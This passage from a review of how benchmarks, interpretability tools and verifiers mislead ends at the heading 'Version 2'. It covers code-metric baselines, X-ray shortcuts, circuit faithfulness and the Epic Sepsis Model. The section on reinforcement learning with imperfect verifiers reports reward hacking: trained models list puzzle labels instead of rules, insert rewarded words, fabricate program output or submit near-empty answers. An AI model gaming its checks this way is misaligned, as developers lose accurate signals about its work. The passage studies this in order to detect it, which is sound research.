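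The judge agreed with the reviewer on 95 of 99 safety checks, which was a clear improvement but less than the 100% Roy had required.

The reviewer then rescored the eight disputed answers, mixed with twelve undisputed ones, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Six of the reviewer's scores changed, all towards the judge's, and agreement on the safety checks rose to 99 of 99. The scores for the undisputed answers stayed the same, so the reviewer had not simply become inconsistent. But rescoring mainly disputed answers tends to raise agreement, because it is unlikely to find errors that the judge and the reviewer share. Roy acknowledges this and reports that agreement before the rescoring was 95 of 99.

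Roy also had a reviewer score 60 of the real answers. The judge matched the reviewer on 98% of the essential items and 93% of the safety checks. For all required items in Bengali, their agreement was 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Roy concedes that this was not adequate by the study's own threshold, which was 0.80 for the test answers. The reviewer's scores showed a slightly larger gap between the languages than the judge's did, so the judge did not exaggerate the difference.

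## Simple baselines and inspection of what a check reads

A high benchmark score is evidence that a check does its task as intended only if a method too simple to do so would score lower. Researchers can test this by running such a method, called a *baseline*, on the same cases. If the baseline scores as well as the check, the benchmark provides no evidence that the check does anything more. Sadhu and colleagues ran bag-of-words classifiers as baselines on seven compliance benchmarks. These classifiers can't apply a rule to a case, but they scored above 0.85 on five of the seven.

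### Counting variables in code

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) built a baseline for detecting security flaws from code metrics, which programmers have long used to measure the size and complexity of code. They computed 23 metrics for each function, such as the number of local variables, the nesting of loops and the number of `goto` statements. A program can count these without working out what the code does. An automatic tool spent ten minutes fitting a classifier to the metrics. They compared the classifier on PrimeVul with five language models they had trained on the same data, and with GPT-4o, which they only prompted.

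| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 20.7% |
| Code metrics | 20.3% |
| PDBERT | 19.5% |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 18.6% |
| LineVul | 18.5% |
| StarCoder2 | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% |
| Random guessing | 4.4% |

The gap between the first two scores is smaller than the uncertainty in either. A classifier that used only the number of local variables reached over 90% of the F1 of one that used all 23 metrics. Going by the published figures, flagging every function would score about 4.6%, only slightly below GPT-4o's score.

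Two methods can have the same F1 and still work differently, so Weissberg and colleagues looked for signs that the language models use the kind of information the metrics capture. They could recover many of the metrics from the models' internal numbers, and giving the models the metrics as extra input changed F1 by less than 0.14 points on average. Neither result proves much, because a model that based its predictions on the security flaws themselves might also encode a function's size, and it would gain nothing from having the number of variables as extra input.

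Their most direct test compared earlier and later versions of each function from the project's history. Changes in the metrics accounted for 42% of the variation in how UniXcoder's output changed, 38% for PDBERT and 25% for LineVul. Real edits change many things at once, so these figures may not show the causal effect that the group claims. For example, a fix that adds a missing length check also adds an `if` statement, and the model could be responding to either. The figure was close to zero for the two largest models, CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder2. The group suspects that these models rely on other simple features, since they are no better at finding flaws, but it did not identify any.

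### A general-purpose model on deepfake benchmarks

Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried a more powerful baseline in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* They took large models that had been trained on ordinary video, images or speech, without labels for real and fake, and *froze* them so that further training could not change them. Each model turns a clip into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*. The group trained only a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

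| Benchmark | Measure | Frozen model with linear classifier | Best specialised detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGVDBench (video) | AUROC | 0.885 | 0.898 |
| Celeb-DF++ (faces) | AUROC | 0.797 | 0.830 |
| ASVspoof 2019 (speech) | Equal error rate | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The equal error rate is the miss rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent, so lower is better. The baseline beat eight of the ten best published detectors on video and seven of eight on faces. Only Effort beat it on both. A version of Effort trained on FaceForensics++ had scored 0.440 on DF26, so a detector that leads on these benchmarks may still fail on newer fakes.

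The comparison makes the baseline look somewhat better than it is. A frozen model produces a different representation at each layer, and Pagon and colleagues report the result from the best layer, apparently chosen by its test score. The choice of layer matters a great deal, because on Celeb-DF++ the AUROC fell from 0.797 at layer 6 to 0.483 at layer 11.

This baseline is also more likely than code metrics to capture something relevant to the problem, because a model trained on huge amounts of natural video may have learned something about how light and movement behave. The safer conclusion is that designing a network specifically for deepfakes adds little on these benchmarks.

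The group also found that generators were usually easier to detect if their clips were more similar to the fakes in the training data than to real footage. Some of the "new" generators in these benchmarks are therefore close to repeats of old ones.

### When a check ties with a baseline

A check may detect what it is meant to detect and still only tie with a simple baseline because the benchmark is too easy. If every refund request in a test contains the word "refund" and no other message does, a rule that searches for that word and an experienced employee will both score 100%.

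Missing information can have the same effect. Many flaws depend on code outside the function, and Weissberg and colleagues think this partly explains why code metrics do so well in comparison. An expert who saw only the function would also have to rely on hints such as its length.

Cases that the baseline gets wrong are more informative. Pagon and colleagues want specialised detectors to be judged on cases where the general-purpose representation fails. On AIGVDBench, that would mean judging them on clips from Wan, Pika and Luma, where the baseline scored 0.63 to 0.70, rather than on the average over all 31 generators. For the shop, the test cases would be the 35 inbox messages that the refund rule got wrong.

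### Which lines set off a flaw detector

On the process view, understanding depends on how a check produces its results, which comparing scores cannot show. Researchers therefore also inspect what a check reads. An *attribution method* scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Integrated gradients, one such method, starts from a blank input, gradually changes it into the real one, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each part along the way.

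Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, applied integrated gradients and three other attribution measures to flaw detectors. They tested the detectors on Big-Vul, where the flawed lines are known. They put each line's attribution score on a scale from 0 to 1 and computed

overlap = Σ min(r, g) / Σ max(r, g)

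where r is a line's score, g is 1 for a flawed line and 0 for any other, and the sums run over all lines of the function. An overlap of 1 would mean that the detector relied on all the flawed lines and nothing else.

Two detectors trained on Big-Vul had F1 scores above 0.9, but their average overlap was only 0.08 to 0.12. Another detector, trained on the Devign collection, correctly flagged a function with an unsafe call to `strcpy`, a command that copies text without checking that it fits. But the highest-scoring lines included one that called `memcpy`, a different copying command. Among the flawed functions in Devign, 766 contain `memcpy` and only 36 contain `strcpy`, so the detector may have learned to treat `memcpy` as a warning sign.

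The average overlaps that Pintore and colleagues report don't establish their conclusion that most correct flags are due to lines without the flaw. The overlap can be low even when the flawed line gets the highest score. Suppose a detector scores the one flawed line in a 30-line function 1 and every other line 0.3. The overlap is 1 / (1 + 29 × 0.3), or about 0.10, which is typical of their results. They don't report the overlap that random scores would give. Also, 426 of the 1,055 flawed functions were too long for the detectors, which read only the beginning of each and may never have received the flawed line.

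Some of the evidence may also legitimately be on other lines. For example, whether a call to `strcpy` is safe depends on how much memory the program has set aside, often on an earlier line.

Detectors trained on Devign had an F1 of 0.10 to 0.13 on the same test and an overlap of 0.09 to 0.14. By this measure, the high-scoring detectors relied on the flawed lines no more than these weak ones did. Either their success came from something else, or the overlap measure is too crude to show the difference.

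### Chest X-rays and the letters in the corner

Attribution is more convincing when researchers follow it with an edit. In 2020, developers reported great success with networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way. Their 408 positive images came from scientific articles and other online sources, and their 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

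Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image and the letters marking the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped these letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four had as large an effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one.

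Some shortcuts would still work at a new hospital, so a test there would not reveal them. Networks could recognise a patient's sex at both groups of hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could get some diagnoses right just by recognising men.

Later work suggests that careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that were each meant to pick up one particular shortcut, and found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three, BIMCV, had supplied the positive images for DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish data. Networks trained on that data also did badly elsewhere, so good curation may not be enough if developers take the negative images from another collection.

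### When attribution maps mislead

The letters on an X-ray are bright and have sharp edges, and an attribution map might highlight them for that reason alone. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with networks that distinguish cats from dogs. They put a faint watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures in one training set, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. The network trained on the first set learned to use the watermark. Its AUROC fell from 0.92 on similar pictures to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

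The maps, however, highlighted the watermark for all three networks, including the one trained without it. Across five attribution methods, whether the test picture had a watermark explained over 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge-finding filter with no access to the network produced similar maps.

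This result undermines conclusions based only on such maps, but not the finding about the X-ray letters, because swapping the letters changed the network's output. Although Clark and colleagues tested pictures rather than code, their result casts more doubt on the evidence about flaw detectors, because Pintore and colleagues didn't edit the highlighted lines to see whether the detector's output changed.

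Other methods may do better, including Grad-CAM, which Clark and colleagues didn't test. A demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trained a network on pictures in which a white square in one corner marked automobiles. On pictures without the square, Grad-CAM's maps still peaked in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a simpler method. Nothing in the corner stood out in those pictures, so the peaks probably reflect what the network had learned.

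*Hide and Seek* (2026) made networks increasingly dependent on a planted shortcut and checked whether attributions to the real content of the images fell as that dependence grew. The attributions fell as expected with the paper's own method, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two image collections, but not reliably with three variants of an older method. In both studies, the researchers had planted the cue themselves and knew what to look for.

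Someone who already suspects a cue can use a simpler test that needs no map. Ravuru and Srivastava use it to screen cues before they start editing texts. They take cases where the cue is present but the right label contradicts it, and compare how often the classifier gives the cue's label there with how often it does so when the cue is absent. In the shop's inbox, six messages contained a listed word but were not refund requests. The rule flagged all six, and none of the other 44 messages that were not requests. With a trained classifier the difference would be smaller, and another feature that tends to occur with the cue could also explain it, so an edit is still needed to confirm the result.

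### Rules for what happens inside a network

Researchers can ask whether a network carries out the right steps, instead of which parts of the input matter. In *Beyond Accuracy: Introducing a Symbolic-Mechanistic Approach to Interpretable Evaluation*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) propose writing down rules that any network doing a task properly must satisfy, then testing them inside the network.

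Their example is turning questions into database queries. A user asks to "pull up url from safekeeping copy", but in the database the table is named `backup` and the column `website`, so the right query is `SELECT website FROM backup`. Those names are in the *schema*, a description of the database. The group trained two small, identical networks, one with the schema in every example and one without.

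| Schema in training | Schema in the test | Names correct | Whole query correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 93.5% | 72.1% |
| No | Yes | 83.6% | 10.4% |
| Yes | No | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 99.1% | 94.0% |

The network trained without the schema predicted 93.5% of table and column names correctly on new questions. It could not have looked the names up, so it must have learned which names usually go with which words, for example, that "url" tends to mean `website`.

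To look inside, the group made 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema. One prompt in each pair had the right column name and the other had a substitute. They measured how strongly each network preferred the right name to the substitute as its answer, using the difference between the two raw output scores. An example passed if it satisfied three rules:

1. Replacing the word in the schema changes the preference by more than 0.4.
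2. The change can be traced to one layer. The group ran the network on the prompt with the substitute, but overwrote the numbers at that word's position in one layer with those saved from the other prompt. This is called *activation patching*. For at least one layer, this had to undo at least 90% of the change in preference that the substitute had caused.
3. The layer that works most often across all the examples also works for this one.

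The network trained with the schema passed on 76 of the 100 pairs, and the one trained without it passed on 59. The difference is modest, given that the second network had never seen a schema in training. This may be partly because the first rule counts a change in either direction, so a network can pass when an unexpected word merely disrupts its output.

The second rule is also weaker than it seems. The two prompts differ in only one word, so patching that word's position in an early layer nearly puts the right word back. In the network trained with the schema, the first three layers accounted for 89% of the passing examples. We would expect this if patching mostly restored the input, so we can learn little from it about what the network then did with the word.

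The two networks differ by 22 points on whole queries, so accuracy does separate them, although Habibi and colleagues argue that it can't because the gap is only about five points on names, compared with 17 on the rules. Testing each network with and without the schema separates them even more clearly, since only the network trained with the schema benefits from it. Part of the other network's drop to 10.4% may come from the unfamiliar prompt format. A cleaner test would be to rename a column in the schema and see whether the query uses the new name, which requires no access to the network's internals.

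Without the second network for comparison, a 76% pass rate would have looked like good evidence of a mechanism for reading schemas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends making such comparisons routine by also running every analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotions. The paper lists similar false findings for networks with random weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a 2018 study that compared attribution maps before and after researchers randomised a network's weights or its training labels. Only two of the methods it tested fully passed.

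### Whether one mechanism covers all inputs

Even a real mechanism may operate only on some inputs. Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a small part of a network that can produce some behaviour on its own. They measure its *faithfulness* by disabling the rest of the network. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole network, and 0 means it does no better than when the circuit is disabled too.

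Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits in three language models on different versions of the same task. In one task, a text lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object on the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits carried over in both directions in 43 of 136 pairs of task versions, in one direction in 86 and in neither in 7. For a task that involved continuing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs carried over, so whether circuits carry over depends on the task.

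A circuit with high faithfulness can also contain more than one mechanism. When the group mixed addition problems with questions about boxes, the search returned one circuit that did well on both. Circuits found for each task separately did badly on the other task, so the joint circuit had probably combined two mechanisms. An inspector who found a circuit that looked sound on one set of cases would therefore need to test it on others, as with the check itself.

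Circuits with different parts don't necessarily work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but those extracted with common words generally worked on rare words too, and vice versa. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the group also trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished them. Rai and colleagues' main result doesn't depend on how circuits looked, because they measured whether the circuits worked on other inputs.

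The faithfulness score also has problems. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers disable the rest of the network, usually by replacing its signals with ones from another prompt or with an average. The circuit then receives inputs that it would never get in normal use. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by four search methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that scored better on a standard faithfulness measure matched the full model's answers less often.

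Some of these reversals may be harmless, because the faithfulness score compares the probabilities of all possible answers, while the group's measure counts only matching final answers. Both involve replacing signals, so neither measures the circuit under normal conditions. But when the group picked 100 persistent reversals and restored some of the network's original signals, the better circuit then scored higher in 96 of them. The replacement signals had therefore contributed to the wrong choice, and a better search method would not have corrected it.

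## Models trained against imperfect checks

A verifier's errors distort only the score when developers use it to test a finished model, but they change the model itself when developers use it for training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a language model writes several answers to a problem, and a verifier compares each one with a known solution or runs it against tests. An accepted answer gets a score of 1 and a rejected one gets 0. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, training makes answers of that kind more common. If it gives every answer the same verdict, the model learns nothing from that problem.

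### How much signal survives random errors

Suppose a verifier makes its errors at random, with one fixed probability for right answers and another for wrong ones. On average, a right answer then earns 1 minus the false rejection rate, and a wrong answer earns the false acceptance rate. The model can learn only from the difference:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

VerifierBench's score is the same quantity multiplied by 100. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. A rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896. A language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502. With that verifier, a right answer's average advantage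 over a wrong one is about half what it would be with a perfect verifier.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a simplified version of training in which the check makes random errors. If J is above zero and the model sometimes gets the answer right, wrong answers eventually disappear, and the errors only slow this down. At zero the model doesn't improve, and below zero wrong answers replace right ones. They found the same change at zero when they trained a small model to write Python. But real training stops after a limited time, so slower learning can mean a lower final score. Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, Rad's models scored 14.6 to 16.0, compared with 20.8 for error-free rewards. The 14.6 came from the runs with more false acceptances.

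The formula can also be too pessimistic. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one suggestion is that the model had already seen many of the problems. A rising score on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the verifier works.

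### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Real verifiers make systematic errors. A checker that doesn't recognise 0.5 as 1/2 will reject it every time, and a test suite that omits an input will always accept a program that fails only on that input. A model trained against these checks can learn to write 1/2 instead of 0.5, which does little harm, but it can also learn to write programs that fail on the untested input.

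Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors of this sort in a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi give the resulting accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% after training with a flawless verifier. The accuracies differed because the model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and mostly still worked out the sum, while the one rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output.

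The formula for J does not predict that collapse because it treats all wrong answers alike, whereas the planted verifier rewarded one particular way of getting the sum wrong. The verifier never rejected a right answer, so J could not fall below zero, and if its errors had been random, accuracy should not have fallen.

The error rate at the start of training was also a poor predictor of how well the trained models would do. One verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the right one. When Egashira and colleagues made it accept near misses on one side only, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the trained models ended up worse. They suspect that the one-sided version pushed the models towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

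False rejections did less damage. When a verifier rejected correct answers written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than it would have with a flawless verifier.

### Lists instead of rules

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a verifier weakness that nobody had deliberately introduced. Their puzzles describe trains going east or west and ask for a general rule that explains the direction. For example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A model could answer with the rule "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". It could also just list the labels, "train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound", but that list can't be applied to any other train. The usual verifier accepts both answers because it checks only whether each train in the puzzle gets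 the right direction.

To tell the two apart, the group renamed the objects and ran the same answer again. For example, train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but the car stays red. The red-car rule still gives the right directions, while the list fails because no train is now called train0. The group counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the usual verifier but failed after the renaming. Some shortcuts looked like rules but had conditions that named particular cars, so they failed too.

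The renaming can't show that a rule is the intended one. For example, the rule "a train is eastbound if it has no blue car" also fits both trains and still fits them after the renaming, and only more trains could rule it out.

The table gives the number of shortcuts among 250 puzzles at each level of difficulty. The last column is the share of hard puzzles for which the model's answer still worked after renaming.

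| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |

Most shortcuts came on the harder puzzles. GPT-5 Mini produced more shortcuts when it reasoned for longer, but longer reasoning also helped it solve far more hard puzzles properly. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, produced 368 of the 500 shortcuts in the table.

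Eight models that, as far as the group could tell, had not been through this kind of training produced no shortcuts. One of them, GPT-4o, solved only 1% of the hard puzzles, so failing to find a rule does not by itself lead a model to list the labels. OLMo-3 32B had been through the training and also produced no shortcuts, but OLMo-3.1, which had more of it, produced 13.

The test's public leaderboard, *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, covers 56 combinations of model and reasoning effort, 30 of which produced no shortcuts. Gemini 3 Flash is one of these, although it solved about as many puzzles as GPT-5. Shortcuts don't always increase with effort. GPT-5 Nano produced 70 at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high, and the open model GPT-OSS 120B produced 4, 57 and 11.

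### Two identical models with different verifiers

Released models differ in too many ways to show what causes the shortcuts, so Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model on the train puzzles, for about 500 steps each. One copy earned its reward from the usual verifier and the other from the verifier that renames the objects, with everything else the same. The researchers scored both copies with both verifiers throughout training, on a scale up to 10.

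For the copy trained with the usual verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The usual verifier's score then kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. For the other copy, the gap stayed close to zero. This difference is good evidence that the usual verifier caused the shortcuts, although there was only one run per verifier, on one kind of puzzle.

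### Weak tests for short programs

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found much less harm from the errors in an ordinary set of programming tests. Zhang chose the main comparison, and the largest loss that would count as acceptable, before running the experiment. Zhang trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, five times with the original tests (about three per task) and five times with a newer set (about 105 per task). About 15% of the untrained model's programs that passed the original tests failed the newer ones.

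After 400 steps, Zhang scored all the models on 292 other tasks, using the larger kind of test set. Those trained with the newer tests scored 0.20 points higher on average. The 95% upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set. However, training had improved the models by only about two points, so a loss of 0.75 would still be about a third of that gain.

The weak tests inflated the reward, which was 8.37 points higher during training than with the newer tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the newer tests and found that 47.6% were wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the newer tests, such as invalid inputs. The experiment therefore compared a verifier that was too lenient with one that was sometimes too strict.

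The model did not learn to look for gaps in the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the newer tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang also examined 11 recurring errors. Among programs that passed the weak tests, untrained models made 9 of these errors at least as often as the trained model did. Training seems to have left existing mistakes uncorrected instead of teaching new ones. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no growth in the share of rewarded programs that failed the newer tests, though for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a rise of four percentage points.

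The gaps in the tests were also easy to find before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per task and noted which tasks had programs that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those tasks failed the newer tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Zhang estimates that repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of these false acceptances.

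### Why the experiments disagree

Helff and Zhang both found inflated rewards, but they disagree about whether the inflation grows. To measure its harm, Helff and colleagues tracked how well the model solved puzzles like those it was training on, while Zhang measured how well it solved other tasks.

The kind of task probably matters. Listing the labels works on every train puzzle, so a model only has to discover the trick once. A gap in a programming test usually helps on only one task. If the tests for a sorting function never try an empty list, that gap doesn't help a model pass the tests for a function that counts vowels. Even on the task with the largest persistent group of wrong programs, the 55 that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different, so the model had not settled on one that worked.

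The errors were also less common in Zhang's experiment, where about two-thirds of the programming tasks had no measurable gap. The usual train verifier, by contrast, accepts a list on every puzzle.

Finally, training can reinforce an error only after the model has come across it. The OLmo model took about 250 steps to do so, and Zhang's smaller models may not have trained long enough. Egashira and colleagues tested this by planting many different phrases. Phrases that were common at the start had strong effects. Rare ones tended to fade if the answers containing them were usually wrong, but spread if those answers were usually right.

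An experiment with larger programming tasks supports the view that frequency matters. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,889 tasks whose original tests had all accepted a plausible wrong patch. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on these tasks, once with the original tests and once with stronger ones. With the stronger tests, the model solved 59.1% of the tasks they used from SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while with the original tests it never got above 55.5% in 350 steps.

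The model trained with the original tests had seemed to be learning faster. By step 250, it had passed 40.9% of its training tasks on all eight attempts, compared with 29.0% for the other model. Both models had the same tasks, so Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to false acceptances. Most of their comparisons use one run per condition, and their model and tasks were both larger than Zhang's, so the frequency of errors may not be the only reason their result differs from Zhang's.

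*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) compares several test sets for training Qwen3-32B. The set that detected the widest range of faulty programs led to the best results on a separate coding benchmark. But the model trained on that set also received partial credit for intermediate progress, which could explain some of the gain.

### Rule-based and model-based maths verifiers

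Developers who train models on maths can check answers with either a rule-based verifier or a language model. Huang, Zeng and colleagues compared the two in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). They collected 8,000 answers to maths problems, labelled them with GPT-4o, and confirmed that the labels agreed closely with people's.

When three popular rule-based verifiers accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But they accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and as few as 78% on a harder set. For instance, the rules can fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", much as the graders in Xin's audit rejected equivalent notation. The verifiers did worse on answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match.

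The group then added a language model to check only the answers the rules had rejected. They tried a small general model and a version of it they had trained further to verify answers. The table shows how many of the wrongly rejected answers each model recovered, and the best average score a Qwen model reached on six maths benchmarks after training with each verifier.

| Verifier | Right answers recovered | Score after training |
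|---|---|---|
| Rules only | | 55.0 |
| Rules and general model | 49% | 57.3 |
| Rules and specially trained model | 62% | 55.6 |

The specially trained verifier was better on the fixed answers but worse as a source of rewards. After about 450 steps, the Qwen model had learned to give some nearly empty or meaningless answers that the verifier accepted. Its reward rose sharply, while its accuracy as judged by GPT-4o fell steeply. The fixed answers had not revealed this weakness because the models that wrote them had not been trained against this verifier.

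The general model had similar weaknesses. When Huang and colleagues tested it with misleading answers, it accepted more than 20% of those in several categories. The Qwen model never exploited this in training, and the researchers suspect it was too weak to find such answers. If so, a verifier that is safe for training one model may not be safe for training a stronger one.

Another verifier, xVerify, was much harder to mislead. It accepted at most about 1% of misleading answers of the main kinds, and in training its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts. The group suggests this is because xVerify gives its verdict without first writing out reasoning, which a misleading answer could steer. But xVerify was also trained differently, which may explain some or all of the result.

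Gupta and Joshi describe a later attempt by Li's group to repair a model-based verifier. With the original verifier, the trained model's performance collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on a set of maths problems, mostly because the model had learned to submit empty answers. Training the verifier on examples that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses seen across two sets of problems. The average number of false acceptances over ten runs fell from 655 to 42. A new search still found inputs that the repaired verifiers accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi also note that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so results may differ for other models.

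### What the training record can't reveal

A model's reward can rise while its accuracy falls, even if the verifier never rejects a right answer. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of the model's answers at first, and a tenth of the accepted answers are wrong. The model is then right 45% of the time. If the verifier later accepts 90% of the answers, but 60% of the accepted answers are wrong, the reward has nearly doubled and the model is right only 36% of the time.

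Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the verifier's verdicts can't be used to distinguish this from real progress. Imagine two cases with the same model, problems and verifier, where every accepted answer is right in the first but some are wrong in the second. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. A program that uses only this record can't tell the cases apart, and it can't guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking the loss of right ones.

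The proof assumes that nobody uses other knowledge about which answers are right. A person who reads "train0 is eastbound" can see that it isn't a general rule, and the renaming test applies the same knowledge automatically. Moya and colleagues propose independently checking a sample of accepted answers, then adjusting training to make confirmed errors less likely and confirmed right answers more likely. The adjustment must outweigh the reward for errors. In their experiment with a language model, accuracy had been falling while the reward rose, and the correction reversed the fall.

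A developer needs more outside checking when a verifier's errors teach the model a harmful habit than when they only stall training. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier in one step out of ten restored most of the lost progress when training had only stalled. When the faulty verifier rewarded a harmful habit, accuracy still collapsed with that much checking, and they had to use the perfect verifier in every second step to prevent it.

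## Checks in daily use

Egashira and colleagues could use a perfect verifier because they knew the answer to every sum. Hospitals and security teams have no such verifier, but they do have records of how a check performs on incoming cases, month after month, and of how people change it after it makes a mistake. These records rarely include a control group, so nobody can tell what would have happened without the check. They also contain few of the check's misses, because people investigate alerts and seldom look at cases that raised none.

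### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019, and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. Their figures imply these numbers of stays:

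| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis.

The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition was imprecise.

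The timing of a sepsis prediction matters because staff who suspect sepsis order tests and drugs, and those orders go into the records the model uses. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model did no better than a coin toss with data from before any treatment or tests. HealthITAnalytics reports that its accuracy was about 53% with data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspects that the data encode clinicians' suspicions. If so, the model relied on a surface cue that predicts sepsis fairly well but doesn't help doctors who already suspect it.

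The results also depended on the patients. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The study didn't measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

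### Version 2

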